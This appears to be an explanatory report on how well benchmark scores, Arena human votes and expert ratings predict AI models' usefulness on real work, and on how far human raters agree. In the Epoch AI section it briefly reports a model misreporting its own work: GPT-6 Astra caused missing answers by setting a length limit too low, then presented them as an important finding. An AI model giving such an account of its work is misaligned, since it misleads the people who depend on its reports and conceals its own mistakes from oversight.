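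The two methods are more likely to put a pair of models in the same order when the models are further apart in ability. Each method compares two scores, so its own contribution to the gap between them has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If these contributions follow a bell curve and the models are 2 points apart in ability, each method puts the better model first 68% of the time. The methods agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.68² + 0.32², or 57%, of cases. For two models 10 points apart, they agree 98% of the time.

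The Estonian results show a similar fall in real data. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between exam accuracy and human votes is 0.84 across all twelve models, slightly below the published 0.86. It drops to 0.54 without the three small models that scored under 60% on the exams and finished in the last three places with voters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 90.0% on the exams, but GPT-4o scored 0.545 with voters and Gemini 0.699. DeepSeek V3 scored 82.0% on the exams but 0.746 with voters, higher than both. With only nine models, the interval around 0.54 runs from about -0.19 to 0.89, so the size of the fall is unclear.

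Researchers in machine translation met this problem before modern chatbots existed. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined how well automatic translation scores, rather than quiz scores, matched human marks in the 2019 WMT contest. The best known of these scores, BLEU, counts short runs of words that a translation shares with one by a person. For 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marks, which fell to 0.81 without the two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, another automatic score, fell from 0.92 to -0.01, because almost all of it had come from the difference between those two systems and the rest.

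The results from Mathur and colleagues also give reason to distrust a low correlation among the top systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the human marks was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and -1 for those ranked first to fourth. The two groups differ by only one system, so a change in BLEU's quality can't explain the reversal. When four systems have nearly equal scores, small errors decide their order, and the correlation can take almost any value. The researchers concluded that they had too few systems to tell whether automatic scores really work less well for strong systems.

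The same effect appears between two tests without human votes. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI can predict the results of changes at a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes because the scores in fourth to eighth place were so close.

Noise alone can keep the correlation between human rankings and test scores low, even if both measure exactly the same thing. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the gap between two models that score around 80% is about 2.8 points, or roughly 2 points of noise per model. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, half of the variance in their measured scores is noise. The test's highest expected correlation with a perfectly measured human ranking is then √0.5, or about 0.71. Human votes are also noisy,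 which lowers the correlation further.

### A study that would settle it

A better study would need many current models of similar strength. For a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 models, but -0.19 to 0.86 with ten. Test scores for that many models already exist. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) used Artificial Analysis' results from November 18, which included 30 models with complete scores on nine benchmarks. Of those models, 19 had come out since the start of October. The main expense would be collecting human ratings of the same 30 models under one set of rules.

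A study should also compare human ratings with answer-key scores for the same answers. The prompts could be ordinary requests that contain something checkable, such as a tenant asking how long a landlord has to return a deposit and what to write if the deadline has passed. Raters would choose between two replies without seeing the key, and a lawyer would separately check the deadline in each. A correct reply can be less pleasant to read than a wrong one, so the study would show how people weigh accuracy against pleasantness.

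Raters should say both which reply they prefer and which they think is correct. Someone who prefers a wrong reply may have missed the mistake, or noticed it and liked the reply anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a single overall vote, like those in Arena's factuality audit.

The researchers would then need to separate noise from real disagreement. They can split the votes at random into two halves, score the models on each half, and compare the two sets of scores to estimate the reliability of the full set of votes, meaning the share of the variation in the models' scores that isn't noise. They can do the same with the test questions. Dividing the measured correlation between human and test scores by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. If the measured correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are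 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected figure is 0.40/√0.42, or about 0.62.

The results should also show how often the two methods disagree about pairs of models that are 1, 3 or 10 points apart on the test, because a single overall correlation doesn't show this. If the corrected correlation among the leading models is close to 1, a longer test could replace most of the votes. If it stays near 0.6 with a reasonably narrow interval, the votes and the test measure different things, and only results from real work, such as Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks, can show which ranking is more useful to an employer.

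## Do test scores predict how well real work gets done?

An employer who buys a model wants letters written, bugs fixed or patients properly advised. Defenders of quiz benchmarks and of human ratings both say their scores show which model will do such work best. To check either claim, researchers need a separate measure of how the work turned out. Some have people do a task with a model and then check the result. Others ask experts to inspect a model's finished work as they would a colleague's.

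### Quiz questions turned into conversations

Chang and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested how well a model's quiz score predicts the results people get when they use it. For ChatBench, they took 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, after screening out faulty ones. They recruited 650 people through Prolific for the main study. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the nine chatbot questions, some participants tried each one alone first, while the others could use the chatbot immediately. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

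The researchers also gave every question to each model alone, 50 times. When the models could reply only with a letter, as in the usual MMLU set-up, their accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer in their own words, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the gap came from the quiz's answer format.

GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and answered in their own words. When people used the models, the lead was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who tried the question themselves first. The quiz therefore ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated how much the choice between them mattered to users.

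A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a person submits the model's own answer with probability q and otherwise relies on their own knowledge, which is right with probability u. If the model alone is right with probability m, the person's accuracy is

qm + (1 − q)u

The second term is the same for both models, so a 25-point gap between the models becomes a gap of 25q points between their users. A 9-point gap between users implies that q is 0.36, and a 5-point gap implies that it is 0.20. Real conversations are more complicated than this, partly because users caught some of Llama's mistakes, which also narrows the gap. But if q is about 0.36, a 3-point lead on a test becomes a lead of only about one point among the people using the model.

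Quizzes score a model as if a user asks the exact question, gets an answer and accepts it. Only 34% of the conversations went that way. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, the model had given them the right answer in only 36% of conversations. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first message wasn't a close copy of the question, and users often left out information the model needed.

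The chatbots still helped more than they harmed. When people tried a question before using a chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right with its help, and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Llama's users did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. GPT-4o's users did better than GPT-4o alone on 15% and worse on 57%.

A model's accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions its users would get right. The correlation was about 0.45, but it should have been around 0.9 if working with a person made no difference. Chang and colleagues then trained an AI model on the real conversations to play the part of a user. On new questions, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy for GPT-4o was 0.63, clearly higher than the 0.49 for the model alone. For Llama, the gain was small, from 0.61 to 0.65.

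### A trial in which chatbots didn't help

Chatbots helped their users even less in the Oxford-led medical trial described earlier. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, and the study covered ten medical scenarios.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of urgency | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

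Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. The control group is essential because 34.5% could have been a big improvement if people without a chatbot had managed only 10%.

Differences between the tasks may explain why chatbots helped in ChatBench but not in this trial. ChatBench participants saw the whole question and chose from four options. In the medical trial, people had to decide which symptoms to mention, then work out which of the chatbot's suggestions mattered. The thyroid patient would have the same difficulty, since he may not know that bleeding during his operation is relevant.

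All the models in these two studies are old. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms might do much better, but a quiz couldn't measure that improvement if its questions already include every relevant fact.

### Finished work, compared with a professional's

Models can also complete a job on their own. OpenAI, which sells its own models, tested this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts then compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best models of the time were approaching the professionals' quality.

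The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. If a model wins about half of 220 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough for a rough overall judgment, but five tasks are too few to show whether a model is ready for a particular occupation.

The Remote Labor Index, launched around the same time, gave a much less favorable result. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis, worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

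Newer models do better but still fail most of the freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Every earlier agent had scored below all three, so when Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, every agent tested was still failing more than nine in ten projects. Some of the improvement may come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

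The results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can both be right, because the two benchmarks sample different work. A model that writes a good legal memo may be unable to edit a video. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context about a task. In an ordinary job, workers often have to find that context themselves.

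### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a closer comparison, because a program can test the same work that an expert reviews. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a program runs tests to check whether the patch fixes the problem. On a real project, a maintainer also has to read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

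For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI patches covering 95 problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers would now accept only 68% of them.

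METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as people's would score 100%. After this adjustment, the average merge rate was 24 points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23% before the adjustment.

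The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and it doesn't account for bad patches they wrongly accept. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one change rather than every valid solution. METR looked for such errors by showing the maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 problems. It found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem, but with so few problems, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

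Whether the tests rank models correctly matters more to someone choosing between them. The tests did show the large improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which maintainers also saw. But Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its merge rate was barely higher. More of its patches worked but were too poorly written to merge. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

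METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference mostly disappears when GPT-5 is left out. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better.

### The same index score, 17 points apart

In the newest of these comparisons, Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. For the October 2026 round, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

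In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff marked the models' work against the requirements they would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes.

Some of the failures would be hard to catch with an answer key. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' replies too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

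Claude Fable 5.2 pulled ahead in the November round, which Epoch AI published on November 17. Hong reports that it averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Astra therefore left about twice as many requirements unmet (35% compared with 18%). The gap matters for choosing an assistant, but not yet for deciding whether to let either model work alone, because both still fell short of the standard for employees.

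Whether the 17-point lead is real depends on how much the gap between the models varies from task to task. Assuming the November round also had 11 tasks with one attempt each, a standard deviation of 20 points in that gap would give a margin of error of about 13 points on the average, and the lead would probably be real. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20 points, and the lead could be chance.

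Models with equal index scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software. Research design and graphics may depend on abilities that the index hardly measures. The index was probably more useful for separating strong models from much weaker ones. In October, models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks, and these models also trail the leaders on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

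Other work can produce the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published nine days after Epoch's report, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, whereas Epoch tested the jobs its own staff do. Based on this evidence, a law firm and a research group could reasonably choose different models.

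Epoch's average also leaves out some work that models can already do. Its researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks like this, its scores could stay flat while models take over more of the staff's work.

### Do satisfied users do better?

Human ratings would be a good guide to usefulness if people who liked working with a model also got better results. There is little evidence on this because few studies measure both satisfaction and results. Arena's audit found only a weak link between votes and factual accuracy, but factually accurate answers aren't always useful.

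In a 2025 experiment by METR, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, with AI tools randomly allowed on some tasks and forbidden on the rest. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. They were judging their speed, not their satisfaction, and the tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them, even in work they know well.

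Researchers who measure both also need to compare models as well as users. Here are invented results for two models with 100 users each:

| | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80 | 60 |
| Satisfied users who succeeded | 45 | 48 |
| Dissatisfied users | 20 | 40 |
| Dissatisfied users who succeeded | 5 | 12 |
| All users who succeeded | 50 | 60 |

User satisfaction can predict which users succeed without showing which model helps more users succeed. With either model, satisfied users succeed much more often than dissatisfied ones (66% compared with 28% across both models). Yet Maple has more satisfied users, while Rowan has more users who succeed. Maple might be more encouraging, for example, so that people are happy with work that isn't good enough.

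### What would settle the question

A decisive study would measure test scores, human ratings and work results for the same models. The housing charity could randomly assign caseworkers to handle each new case with one of several models or without AI. It would record how long the caseworker took to get a letter ready to send, and a lawyer who didn't know which model was used would check the letter for mistakes. The caseworker would rate the model before seeing the lawyer's verdict. Researchers could then see whether test scores, Arena scores or caseworkers' ratings best predicted the quality of the letters and the time they took.

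A single charity has too few cases to distinguish models of similar quality. If about 60% of letters are good enough to send unchanged, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models requires about 1,500 letters per model. Arena's agent leaderboard works on a much larger scale, but it relies heavily on users to say whether a job is done. Arena could have experts check a random sample of finished jobs, including those whose users said nothing. That would show whether the models with the most satisfied users also do the best work.

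Smaller organisations can contribute by testing each new model on their own work, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes. Before each round, they should write down what test scores and public votes predict, so that nobody can pick the best-matching benchmark afterwards. It would take many such comparisons to judge how well scores predict real work, as Epoch's two autumn rounds show. In October, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on Epoch's index, but the two tied on Epoch's work. In November, their successors roughly tied on the index but finished 17 points apart on the work.

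## How far do raters agree with one another?

Two qualified people can reach different verdicts on the same work. In METR's study, maintainers would have accepted 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Arena votes, caseworkers' marks and Epoch AI's hand grading also depend on who does the judging. Anyone using a human score needs to know how often another rater would have given the same verdict, and whether raters disagree because of mistakes or because they want different things.

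### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither rater is paying attention. Two people who each pick model A nine times out of ten without reading the answers will agree on about 82% of comparisons, because they both pick A 81% of the time and both pick B 1% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

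κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. Here are two invented pairs of raters who each judge 100 comparisons:

| | Votes split evenly | Each rater picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 80 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
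| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | -0.11 |

The two raters in the second pair each pick B ten times, but never in the same comparison, so their 80% agreement comes entirely from comparisons where both pick A.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing marks and numerical scales:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For marks on a numerical scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two raters' marks for the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the data. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in marks comes from the items themselves:

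ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(rest))

The second term in the denominator is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others. The third is all the remaining variance, including that from lapses of attention and from one rater's liking for a particular answer.

Both alpha and this form of the ICC count a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose Ivy scores four letters 4, 5, 4 and 5, and Omar scores the same letters 1, 2, 1 and 2. They prefer the same letters, but alpha is -0.58 and the ICC is 0.07. If both mark every model's letters, Omar's strictness lowers all the models' scores equally and does not change their ranking.

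The coefficients also fall when the items hardly differ. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far each model recognised the problem from day to day. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly negative for four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout. The raters agreed most about those four models, but alpha was low because the scores barely varied.

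No single threshold separates good agreement from bad. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", but Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that the label comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. Caban also examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share across the field could be higher or lower.

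### Agreement on Arena

In a 2024 check of Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up the facts.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
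|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won 76% to 81% of the battles according to voters and 83% to 89% according to the experts, so much of this agreement would occur by chance. If chance agreement is estimated from those win rates, kappa ranges from about -0.1 to 0.4 between voters and experts, and is about 0.5 and 0.2 between the two experts. These figures are rough because the win rates and the agreement rates may treat ties differently.

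The check is good evidence that voters can identify a much better model, but weak evidence that they can spot the individual cases where that model didn't give the better answer, or rank two models as close in quality as today's leading ones.

Ties can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, human raters gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they chose opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner.

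### Agreement among professionals

Experts don't always agree with one another more than members of the public do. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five experts mark 1,050 answers about company reports from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy. Alpha ranged from -0.07 to 0.13, which is close to what random marks would produce. Mohsin calculated alpha separately for each model, and the answers from any one model may have varied little in quality, which would lower alpha.

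Psychiatrists agreed a little more in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three of them trained together for 90 minutes, then marked 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities. They agreed less about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

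In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, doctors had the simpler task of judging whether an answer met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors said yes 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65%, and kappa is a little under 0.4.

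Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Discarding the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

The wording of the question seems to matter more. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts to rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on the question. The experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (a kappa of 0.77) and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29), which, unlike advice, raters have to infer.

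AstraZeneca found a similar spread when it tested its drug discovery assistant. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers judge answers to 30 questions. Multi-rater kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and staying within scope. One researcher marked a single answer as falling short of the intended scope, while another marked 13.

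Kappa was 0.54 for all four qualities combined, but the separate figures average at most about 0.36. The combined figure is higher because it also counts agreement that some qualities scored better than others overall. Agreement on individual questions can therefore be poor even when the published coefficient is higher.

Raters can also agree almost perfectly. Nine people rated 300 AI answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.97. The answers must have differed in ways that all nine could easily see. Answers from two leading models are unlikely to differ so clearly.

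### Why an average can be steadier than the people behind it

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make an average useless, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater's marks, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the three psychiatrists, the overall ICC was 0.269 for a single rater. For the average of all three, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which matches the value Jafari and colleagues report.

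A bigger panel helps more. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On one measure, the paper reports an ICC of 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of 15 experts. But only eight to ten experts rated each session, and with nine raters the formula gives 0.69.

A model's overall score also averages over many answers, which makes it even steadier. In Mohsin's study, alpha for conciseness was at most 0.05, so the five experts hardly agreed about which of a model's answers were concise. Yet all five gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest, though one scored GPT-4 equally high.

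The experts agreed much less about which model was best overall, because the models' average scores ranged only from 3.92 to 4.08. Based on the average of each expert's five marks per model, three experts ranked GPT-4 first, one ranked Claude first and one ranked Gemini first. Gemini's rank varied from first to last. Raters who rank models reliably on a quality where the models differ a lot can therefore still produce an arbitrary ranking on one where the models are close.

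### Agreeing on a mistake

The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, but people often make the same mistake. Suppose 100 people who have the same question as the thyroid patient compare a warm reply that blames the wrong blood vessel with a curt one that names the right vessel. If 90 choose the warm reply, the raters agree well, but most of them have chosen the wrong answer. Asking another 1,000 people would measure that preference more precisely, but the warm reply would still be wrong.

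Some of this probably happens on Arena. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If many voters overlook the same error, their agreement will look like evidence of quality. Caban makes the same point about raters who all see misleading evidence.

Raters can therefore agree closely without their marks being valid, but low agreement limits how valid the marks can be. A measure with reliability R can't be expected to correlate above √R with anything else. That limit is about 0.52 for one psychiatrist's marks and about 0.72 for the average of three. Even if the panel's average opinion perfectly predicted which replies help patients, one psychiatrist's marks would be a mediocre predictor.

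### Telling mistakes from taste

More raters or better instructions will reduce the effect of disagreement that comes from carelessness. But if raters disagree because their tastes differ, adding more of them will only give a more precise average of different opinions. Researchers can start to separate the two causes by asking the same person to judge the same answers again.

Suppose each rater has a settled view of which answer is better but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. A rater who judges the same comparison twice will then give the same verdict 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two raters with identical taste will also agree 82% of the time. If two raters agree on only 70% of comparisons, their settled views must differ on about 19%, because 0.81 × 82% + 0.19 × 18% is roughly 70%.

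Few studies have raters repeat their judgments, and those that do use small samples. The AstraZeneca researchers saw five questions twice and gave the same mark 82% of the time. Their kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count for more, was 0.69 between a researcher's own repeated marks and 0.59 between different researchers. Each researcher's inconsistency could therefore explain much of the disagreement between them, though five questions are too few to be sure. It can't easily explain why one of them found 13 times as many answers below the intended scope as another.

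People are least consistent when they have only a slight preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of AI replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent about replies they had called "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. Excluding slight preferences makes the data more consistent but removes the close comparisons that matter most for ranking similar models.

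Interviews can reveal that raters disagree because they apply different standards, not because they are careless. In the psychiatrists' study, raters scored whether the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 because the AI didn't explicitly say that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4, and averaging those scores to 3 would represent neither view.

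Here the researchers could replace the general question with two specific ones, asking whether the reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI and whether it includes a suggestion to seek professional help. The two psychiatrists could give the same answers and still disagree about which matters. Someone would then have to decide which standard the product should meet.

Better test questions can also reduce disagreement. In HealthBench, the odds that physicians would disagree were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain even with clearer questions.

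### A ranking for each person

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average Spearman correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture what most users prefer.

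The votes don't support so strong a conclusion. These users entered an average of 59 prompts each, or about six battles per model. Suppose everyone had the same taste and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six votes per model, chance would add noise with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The correlation between one person's results and the true win rates would then average only about 0.6.

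The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is also suspicious, because both figures come from the same votes. With so few battles, Bradley–Terry can give an extreme score to a model that won or lost every time. Elo limits how much each battle can change a rating, which keeps the scores closer together. The near-zero figure is therefore more likely to result from the method than from 115 people having almost no preferences in common.

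Real differences in taste probably exist, as the rankings by age in HUMAINE suggest. To measure them for individuals, researchers could split each person's votes in half and test whether one half predicts the other better than other people's votes do. This would take far more than 59 votes per person.

### When groups prefer different models

Groups are easier to study because they supply more votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose models when groups disagree. A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with each model's probability set so that the picked model wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent.

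If one model beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier example where Fir beat Hazel, Hazel beat Larch and Larch beat Fir, each by 60% to 40%, the lottery picks each model a third of the time. Unlike a Bradley–Terry ranking, the lottery doesn't require preferences to form a single order.

A maximal lottery can still neglect a small group. Suppose English speakers cast 80% of the votes and prefer Fir to Hazel 70% of the time, while Spanish speakers cast the other 20% and prefer Hazel 60% of the time. Fir wins 64% of all votes, so the lottery always picks Fir.

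Khalaf and colleagues therefore suggest a robust lottery, which makes the worst result for any group as good as possible. In this example, it picks Fir two thirds of the time and Hazel one third. Its worst win rate is 43.3% in both groups. Compared with always using Fir, that is about 3 points higher for Spanish speakers, but for English speakers it is a fall from 50%.

On Arena votes grouped by language, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one also picked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Robust lotteries also improved results for the worst-served groups on votes the researchers had set aside, which is good evidence that at least some of the differences between groups are real.

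The figures on reversed preferences are less convincing. For the five pairs of models that divided language groups most, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. But if every group liked both models equally, noise alone would make two groups differ about half the time.

The method is most useful for choosing a shortlist, or for a service that can't identify which group a user belongs to. A service that can detect when someone is writing in Spanish could simply give that person the model that Spanish speakers prefer.

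### Voters who became harder to please

Raters' standards can also change over time. In November, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used old votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether people judged the same models more harshly as better ones came out (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

One analysis of 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 compared earlier votes with later ones for each of 2,231 pairs of models. It included only models whose versions were fixed, so any change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

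For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. The stronger model's share of votes with a winner had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

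A change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

Harder prompts are a more plausible alternative explanation. After the researchers adjusted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty, the rise was still about 1.6 points a month. On easy English prompts, it was 1.3. But the data didn't include the text of the prompts, so the prompts may have become more demanding in ways these measures missed. The study also can't show whether voters expected more or got better at spotting flaws, or whether the trend continued after August 2024.

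The drift can hide real progress from someone who looks only at the share of "both are bad" votes. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet that share barely changed across the whole site, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Arena's main scores depend on which answer wins, so this drift should affect them much less than ratings on a fixed scale. Suppose the housing charity's caseworkers give one model's letters an average of 4.2 in January and a new model's letters 4.1 in July. If they would give the January letters only 3.9 in July, the new model is better despite its lower score.

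The charity can check for drift by mixing some January letters into the July round without telling the caseworkers. If marks for the old letters have fallen by 0.3, it can add 0.3 to the new marks before comparing the two rounds. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 models, using votes on other models to estimate drift. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

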